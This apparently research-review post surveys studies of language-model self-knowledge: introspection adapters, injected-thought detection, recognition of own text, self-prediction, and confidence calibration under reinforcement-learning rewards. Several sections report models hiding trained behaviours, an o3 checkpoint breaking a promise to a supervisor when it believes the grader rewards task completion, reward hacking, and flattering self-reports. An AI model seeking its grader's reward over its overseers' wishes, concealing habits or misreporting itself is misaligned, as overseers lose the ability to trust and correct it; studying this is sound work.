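*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that models contain information about their trained habits. The researchers gave many copies of a model different habits, such as mentioning tidal pools in every context or introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one shared adapter that made each copy describe its own habit, and applied it to models it hadn't been trained on.

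Every model gets the same adapter, so the information about a particular model's habit must come from that model's own weights. On a benchmark of 56 models that had been trained not to confess their hidden behaviours, 50 gave at least some correct descriptions with the adapter. Even a rank-1 version worked to some extent. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter brings out existing self-knowledge rather than teaching a new ability.

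However, the shared adapter also supplies plausible habits for models to report, and it often produces false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to models without any specially trained habit, the models tended to report habits from the adapter's training examples. In another test, a model had 52 implanted behaviours that all served the aim of getting a high score from a reward model. It reported 16 of the behaviours but never mentioned the aim.

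Older habits were also harder to elicit. Two hidden behaviours appeared in 22% and 26% of reports when training added them after the adapter was finished, but in only 8% and 10% when the adapter was trained on a model that already had them. Even the lower figures are above the 0% that direct questioning had produced. These results suggest that a detailed self-model would be harder to elicit than recent changes, because it would consist mostly of long-standing habits.

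### Noticing a change inside the network

Pretraining seems to give a model much less usable knowledge of its internal states. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (March 2026), researchers added a vector representing a concept such as bread to a model's activations, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model shows some awareness only if it answers yes more often with an injection than without one.

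The pretrained version of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, failed this test. It said yes in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one. The post-trained version said yes in 38% of trials with an injection and never without one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, which was tested after each training stage, the pretrained version and the version after supervised fine-tuning both failed. The ability first appeared after DPO, which came before reinforcement learning, so outcome rewards weren't its source.

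The researchers then repeated the DPO stage on a smaller scale, training adapters on 5,000 pairs of responses.

| Training of the OLMo model | Yes-rate with an injection minus yes-rate without |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the better responses | −13.5 points |
| DPO with the correct preferences | +14.4 points |
| DPO with randomly shuffled preferences | +0.6 points |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 points |

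The shuffled run used the same prompts and responses as the successful one and lacked only the information about which response in each pair was better. That information, at most one bit per pair or 5,000 bits in all, raised the ability from essentially none to modest, while supervised training on every token of the better responses didn't help. Training on preferences from any one subject area, such as mathematics or code, produced the ability to some degree, so the preferences didn't need to be about introspection.

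This result is a counterexample to the idea that one-bit signals can't produce anything as intricate as self-monitoring. It is still some way from a detailed self-model, because the model in the successful run correctly named the injected concept in only 7% of trials, and a model can notice an artificial disturbance without knowing its own habits or error rates. DPO also differs from outcome rewards because it directly compares two given responses.

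It is less clear whether DPO built the ability or brought out one that was already there. In Gemma, the researchers found features in later layers that promote the answer "no" by default. An injection activates many features in earlier layers, which together suppress this default. The pattern was much weaker in the pretrained model, which the researchers take as a sign that post-training develops the mechanism rather than just revealing it. But 5,000 bits of preferences are too few to specify much of a mechanism with hundreds of thousands of contributing features, so pretraining probably supplied most of the parts and the preferences helped to connect them.

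Post-training also hides some of the ability. Models learn to deny having thoughts or feelings, as well as to refuse harmful requests. Removing the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations raised detection of weak injections from 11% to 64%, and false alarms from zero to 7%. In a separate experiment, a single trained vector raised detection of concepts outside its training data by 75 percentage points, with no false alarms. A model that fails to report something about itself may therefore lack the knowledge or have learned not to express it.

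### What pretraining text can't contain

Pretraining text describes people's mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit, and earlier AI systems. A model can learn from this text what overconfidence is, what a language model is, and that language models have often struggled with long multiplication. This gives the model a generic picture of an AI and the concepts it needs to describe itself. But the text was written before the model existed, so it can't include the model's own test results.

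Suppose two models of different sizes train on the same text, and one gets 30% of long multiplications right while the other gets 80%. The text's descriptions of how well language models multiply are the same for both, so they can't give each model its own rate. A model that relies on these descriptions will describe a typical AI of the past, which may be much weaker than itself.

The calibration results show a partial way around this limit. The text is the same for both models, but the loss depends on each model's own predictions, so training can fit each model's confidence to its own accuracy. This works best for short answers, and it doesn't provide a list of the model's unusual weaknesses or an estimate of how often a long piece of reasoning will succeed.

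Reinforcement learning then makes any error rates the model stored during pretraining out of date. A read-out of the model's current state might stay accurate, but the Mistral comparison suggests that post-training can miscalibrate it. Correcting the overall level of confidence might take only a few bits. Learning about new strengths and weaknesses that vary by type of problem would require evidence from the model's own attempts, and the objection still applies to these.

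## What do tests show about reinforcement learning and self-knowledge?

If a finished model knows something about itself, it could have learned it at any stage of training. To attribute that knowledge to reinforcement learning, researchers have to compare the same model before and after that stage, or compare identical copies trained in different ways, but many tests of self-knowledge include neither comparison.

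### Recognising its own writing

Asvin G. and Lindsey measured models' entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, as they read different texts. Five post-trained models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers, so the result can't be explained by one model writing more predictable text than the rest. Models of around 2 billion parameters showed essentially no difference in entropy between their own answers and those of other models, but in models of around 70 billion the difference reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token.

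Checkpoints of OLMo-3 32B, an open model, saved after each training stage show when the model becomes more certain on its own text than on other models' text. The pretrained version was about equally uncertain on both. After supervised fine-tuning, the model was more certain on its own text, but only when that text was in the assistant's turn of a conversation. After DPO, the effect also appeared in the user's turn and in text without a conversation format. Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards then widened the gap modestly in all three settings, most strongly outside the assistant's turn.

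OLMo trained on its own output only in the last stage, so training on text from elsewhere is enough to start this kind of recognition. The content of the rewards may have contributed little even to the final widening. Asvin G. and Lindsey cite work in which GRPO lowers entropy with random rewards, as a side effect of how it limits the size of each update. They leave open whether on-policy training could produce a different kind of recognition.

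The effect may also involve less self-knowledge than "recognition" suggests. A model mostly generates tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text is rarely surprising. Even a pretrained Llama model became more certain as unsurprising text accumulated, and artificially strengthening the internal signal for surprise made the post-trained version less certain. A model with this mechanism could react to its own writing without storing any description of itself.

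Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could also say outright whether someone else had written the opening of its answer, apparently by comparing the text with the topic it had meant to write about. Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced the model's stored record of the question with one from a question about the inserted topic, so that the intention matched the text. The probability of reporting an insertion, which had been between 0.56 and 0.99 in five subject areas, fell below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the fifth. This ability is closer to a self-model, but the experiment used one finished model and doesn't show which training stage the ability came from.

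### Predicting its own behaviour

It is much harder for a model to describe how it tends to behave. Blandfort and Pawar tested this on nine evaluations of behaviour such as bias, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. They used twelve models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. Each evaluation measures the rate of a behaviour under many conditions. The one on giving in to users, for example, measures how often the model abandons a correct answer in each academic subject when the user pushes back. The model predicts its rate for each condition, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

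| Who or what supplied the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from the same description | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself, shown the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, shown the same questions | +0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the exact questions | +0.35 |
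| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

The controls suggest that the +0.24 reflects a rough theory of how AI assistants behave rather than modest self-knowledge. The models did just as well when the question was about "capable AI agents in general". Their answers about themselves also correlated with other models' behaviour almost as strongly as with their own (0.25 versus 0.27).

That could be because models all behave alike, which would leave little individual behaviour to know about. Blandfort and Pawar checked this by estimating how much of the reliable variation in each evaluation was specific to one model. The share ranged from about 4% for which subjects a model finds hard to about 97% for breaking policies as an agent. In both evaluations of policy-breaking, models that had seen the test items scored about 0.2 higher when predicting their own behaviour than when predicting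 that of agents in general. This advantage may not reflect self-knowledge, because other models' predictions about *themselves* matched a model's behaviour better than its own predictions did on one evaluation, and almost as well on the other.

Outcome rewards record success directly, so they should help most with teaching a model which subjects it does well in. Yet from a description alone, a model's account of its strong subjects had a correlation of only 0.06 with its actual results, while other models' results had a correlation of 0.83 with them. A model could therefore have scored well by reporting which subjects are hard for AI in general, without knowing anything specific to itself. A lack of self-knowledge can't fully explain the poor reports, because the models also failed to use general knowledge that would have served almost as well.

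The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. Where a high rate is harmful, models' estimates from a description were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

Three of the models tested, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were frontier models. If large-scale reinforcement learning produced detailed self-models that a model could report, these three would be likely to show it. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, their self-reports were better than smaller models' by only 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which doesn't rule out a real gain. Frontier models also differ from small ones in far more than their reinforcement learning, and the study didn't compare training stages, so it can't determine whether reinforcement learning added or removed self-knowledge. The study also measured what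 models say about themselves, although outcome rewards act on their behavior.

Fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour improved their self-knowledge only on questions like those in the training data. It also changed their behaviour, so the tuned models partly described how they had behaved before fine-tuning. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem.

### Siding with the grader

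In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compared checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run that trained the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 and included no safety training. They asked whether the model did what its users and developers wanted or what it believed the grader, the process that scores it, would reward.

The grader's preferences usually coincide with those of OpenAI's leadership, so the researchers separated them by changing the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

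An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Fourteen coding evaluations with harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, showed a similar but less uniform trend. When the documents contrasted users with the leadership and didn't mention the grader, the effect changed comparatively little during training.

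Both checkpoints come from the same run, so comparing them isolates the effect of further reinforcement learning much better than comparing finished models could. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 before and after its reinforcement learning and found no such effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, though nobody has tested this.

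A model that sides with its grader needs a small self-model. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on it, from reward hacking, which needs no such reasoning. A well-known game-playing agent, for example, earned points by driving its boat in circles without any concept of a reward. The late o3 checkpoint, by contrast, had to connect the documents about a grader with its own task, and that connection is a piece of knowledge about its situation.

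But the documents supplied the facts about the grader, and training increased their influence on the model's choices. A model could follow its grader perfectly without knowing its own error rate or even that it follows its grader. To test for this self-knowledge, researchers could ask the late checkpoint how often it would break such a promise under each belief, and compare its answers with the actual rates of 87% and 9%.

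Højmark and colleagues also cite work by Anthropic on internal representations in Claude Fable 5. The model distinguished environments where cheating was easier from those where it was harder, and the distinction grew during training. Suppressing its representation of the grader lowered its training reward. In this case, knowing about its situation does seem to help the model get reward, and that kind of pressure could build a self-model, but the knowledge is still about the environment rather than the model's own weaknesses.

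### How rewards spread a trait

Several groups have tried to predict which traits reinforcement learning will make more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average level to its covariance with reproductive success, and substitutes reward for reproductive success. Its first experiment used a very simple policy, a table of probabilities for a few actions. Reward depended on an action's quality, and the trait was only correlated with quality. Traits spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative.

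*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for behaviours in language models. If a behaviour appears in a fraction f of episodes, and those episodes have an average advantage Ā, each batch changes the behaviour's log-weight, which sets its odds, by

Δθ = k × f × Ā

where k is a constant of the training recipe. The report found that prevalence after supervised fine-tuning helped to predict a behaviour's later course, but that combining it with the behaviour's reward advantage predicted more accurately.

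The same calculation applies to self-assessment. Suppose a model starts 20% of its long multiplications with a note that it often makes mistakes on them, and the note raises its pass rate from 50% to 60%. The average pass rate is then 52%, so episodes with the note have an average advantage of 0.08 before normalisation. Multiplying the note's frequency by this advantage gives f × Ā = 0.016. If the model writes the note in only one episode in a thousand, the product is about 0.0001, or 160 times smaller. If it never writes the note, the product is zero, however useful the note would be.

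Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring these pressures. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. If 100,000 episodes are spread evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in one environment can earn reward in 1,000 episodes, while a strategy that works in every environment can earn it in all 100,000. A general habit of noticing likely failure would have the same advantage if the model already had the habit to some degree.

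Through "hitchhiking", training can also spread a remark that has no effect on success, if the remark tends to accompany success. For example, a model might pass a problem 50% of the time and write "I'm certain" in 60% of its correct attempts and 30% of its wrong ones. The remark is informative, because 67% of the attempts that contain it are correct. This also gives it a positive average advantage, so training makes it more common. If the model can't fully separate correct attempts from wrong ones, it will start to write "I'm certain" in more of its wrong attempts too. A reward for correctness could thus weaken a true signal of success by reinforcing it. This is an extrapolation from the formula, but it fits much of what researchers have measured.

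### Confidence under a correctness reward

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO with a correctness reward made Qwen3-8B more confident during training, and a measure of its overconfidence on AIME problems rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, reports that such training often makes models much less likely to decline a question. On a factual test, models with stronger reinforcement learning attempted far more questions.

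Further training of any kind might have done the same. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on the same base models. GRPO improved accuracy more but left the models overconfident, while supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration, including on unfamiliar data. This is one of the few results that separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of another form of post-training.

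The paper then looked for the cause in the base models' own attempts. The confidence levels in these attempts, measured as the probability of the final decision token, varied too little to leave much difference for a reward to reinforce. If some attempts had expressed well-judged confidence, a reward might have reinforced them.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared a reward for correctness alone with a reward for both correctness and accurate confidence. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter pretrained Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and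 common sense.

The table gives two measures of confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting answers into bins by confidence. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Both measures are needed because a model that is right 63% of the time and always states 63% confidence has no calibration error, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

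| | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

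After training with the correctness reward, the model evidently stated something close to certainty whatever it answered. A model that always claims 100% confidence has a calibration error equal to its error rate. On HotpotQA, this model's calibration error was 0.37 and its error rate was 37%. On the other tasks, the figures were 0.46 and 46.1%, and its AUROC was 0.50. The calibration error on HotpotQA had fallen from 0.53 as the model learned to get more questions right, but calibration worsened on the other tasks, where it didn't.

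The same model's token probabilities predicted whether its answers were right better than its stated confidence did. On HotpotQA, the average probability it gave to the tokens of its answers separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.50 for stated confidence. On the other tasks, the figures were 0.60 and 0.50. The correctness reward had given no incentive to match stated confidence to the token probabilities.

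### Paying for an accurate number

Damani and colleagues' second reward makes that connection pay. The model states a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and the reward is

z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward works out at

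p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The last term is smallest when q equals p, so the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right. For an answer with a 25% chance of being right, stating 25% confidence gives an average reward of 0.06, while stating 95% gives −0.43.

When the model's stated confidence q equals the probability p that its answer is correct, the expected reward is p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct, and it gains nothing by giving one it knows to be wrong. Some other scoring rules would reward deliberate errors. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer at 25% confidence would earn about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0.

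The confidence reward raised AUROC to 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other tasks, with almost no loss of accuracy. Like a reward of 1 or 0, it supplies at most one bit of information per episode. It can take many values, but q is part of the text that the model wrote, so only the checker's verdict is unknown to someone who has read the answer. If the model writes "95%", for example, the reward will be 0.9975 if the checker marks the answer correct and −0.9025 if it doesn't. The difference in self-knowledge comes from what the reward encourages, not from a higher limit on information.

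The confidence reward can't provide more than one bit per verdict, but it may let GRPO learn from more of the verdicts. When all the attempts in a group fail, a correctness reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from. With the confidence reward, a failed attempt with a stated confidence of 10% loses 0.01 and one with 90% loses 0.81, so the group still produces an update.

It is less clear how much of the result is self-knowledge. When paragraphs are missing from the prompt, a model can often tell that an answer is doubtful without considering its own abilities. The separate classifier, trained on the same questions, answers and verdicts, did nearly as well on HotpotQA. Elsewhere its AUROC was 0.58, compared with the model's 0.68, which is better evidence that the model was using information of its own. Damani and colleagues suggest that a single model benefits from drawing on the internal representations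 that produced its answer, from reasoning about uncertainty, and from having to keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy improves.

The last suggestion is relevant to the fixed-point problem. In on-policy training, each verdict is about an answer the current model has just given, so the model starts to lose reward when its confidence is out of date. This advantage comes from using fresh attempts, and supervised training could have it too if developers kept measuring the pass rates and updating them in the training examples. The experiment compares two rewards under one method, so it can't show that reinforcement learning teaches confidence better than supervised training.

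### Numbers that the model never writes

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a partly negative result from using the same reward to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics. Calibration error fell, but AUROC didn't rise. The model had shifted among a few confidence values it often used until they were about right on average, but it hadn't learned to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

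The cause, they argue, lies in what the model says before reinforcement learning begins. Across three models, fewer than 5% of answers came with a stated confidence below 50%, and the wrong answers were no exception. A policy gradient can reward a low number only when the model writes one. Wang and colleagues prove that the pressure on each confidence value is

probability of writing it × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

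This has the same form as the rule in *Beam Model Technical Report*, with a confidence value in place of a behaviour. If answers have a 25% chance of being right, and the model gives its confidence as "95%" in 999 cases out of 1,000 and "25%" in the other, the upward pressure on "25%" is about 0.0005. If the model used the two values equally often, the pressure would be about 0.12, or 250 times as strong.

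To fix this, they first fine-tune the model with supervised learning. They sample 50 answers to each question, calculate the pass rate, and replace the confidence in each answer with the average of the pass rate and that answer's score (100% if correct, 0% if wrong). At a pass rate of 25%, correct answers get 62.5% and wrong ones get 12.5%. These targets still average 25%, but they also teach the model to distinguish its good attempts from its bad ones. The training set has the same number of examples for each target, so the model gets used to the whole range of numbers. It learns confidence from all the answers but reasoning only from the correct ones.

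With this preparation, models trained by five reinforcement learning methods had lower calibration error and better discrimination across 16 benchmarks, with similar accuracy. All the added information came from pass-or-fail verdicts on the model's own attempts. Training without preparation was therefore limited because the reward could use these verdicts only through numbers the model already wrote, not because there were too few verdicts.

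This may also explain why Damani and colleagues got a better result with the reward alone. They started from a pretrained model, whereas Wang and colleagues started from one that had already learned to reason and to sound confident. The tasks differed too, so this explanation is tentative. In their mathematics experiments, Damani and colleagues found that a preparatory supervised stage on 500 examples gave the best calibration but clearly reduced accuracy on unrelated tasks.

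### Rewarding agreement instead of accuracy

*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) goes further by using no answer key. The model invents tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges the feasibility of each task eight times. The reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority. If six of the eight are "feasible", the reward is 0.75, whether or not the model could do the task.

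Over 30 rounds of training, Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of self-knowledge rose from 33.6% to 43.0%, and Qwen 2.5 7B's rose from 39.2% to 48.3%. The advertised 28% gain is Llama's relative improvement, equal to 9.4 percentage points. On SelfAware, an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 56.1% to 63.1% for Llama and from 62.2% to 68.3% for Qwen.

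This is stranger than anything in the calibration experiments, because the reward depends only on the model's own judgements and so supplies no information about what the model can do. Any true gain must come from training the model to use knowledge it already had more consistently. Kale and Dhami believe that the ability is latent in the model, and the result would be a clear case of elicitation if it measured the right thing.

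These tests may not show that reinforcement learning teaches a model about itself. A model that called every task feasible would earn the full reward. During training, the models drifted towards tasks and keywords that made agreement easy, and Kale and Dhami had to filter these out. Their main test also measures consistency, by checking whether a model's later judgement of a task matches the label it gave the task when generating it. SelfAware is a more independent test, but questions that nobody can answer reveal little about the limits of one particular model.

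The only comparison was with the untrained models. A run with random rewards, or supervised fine-tuning on the majority judgements, would show whether the reward for agreement caused the change. To show that the models had learned their own limits, researchers would also need to measure how often the models completed tasks they had called feasible.
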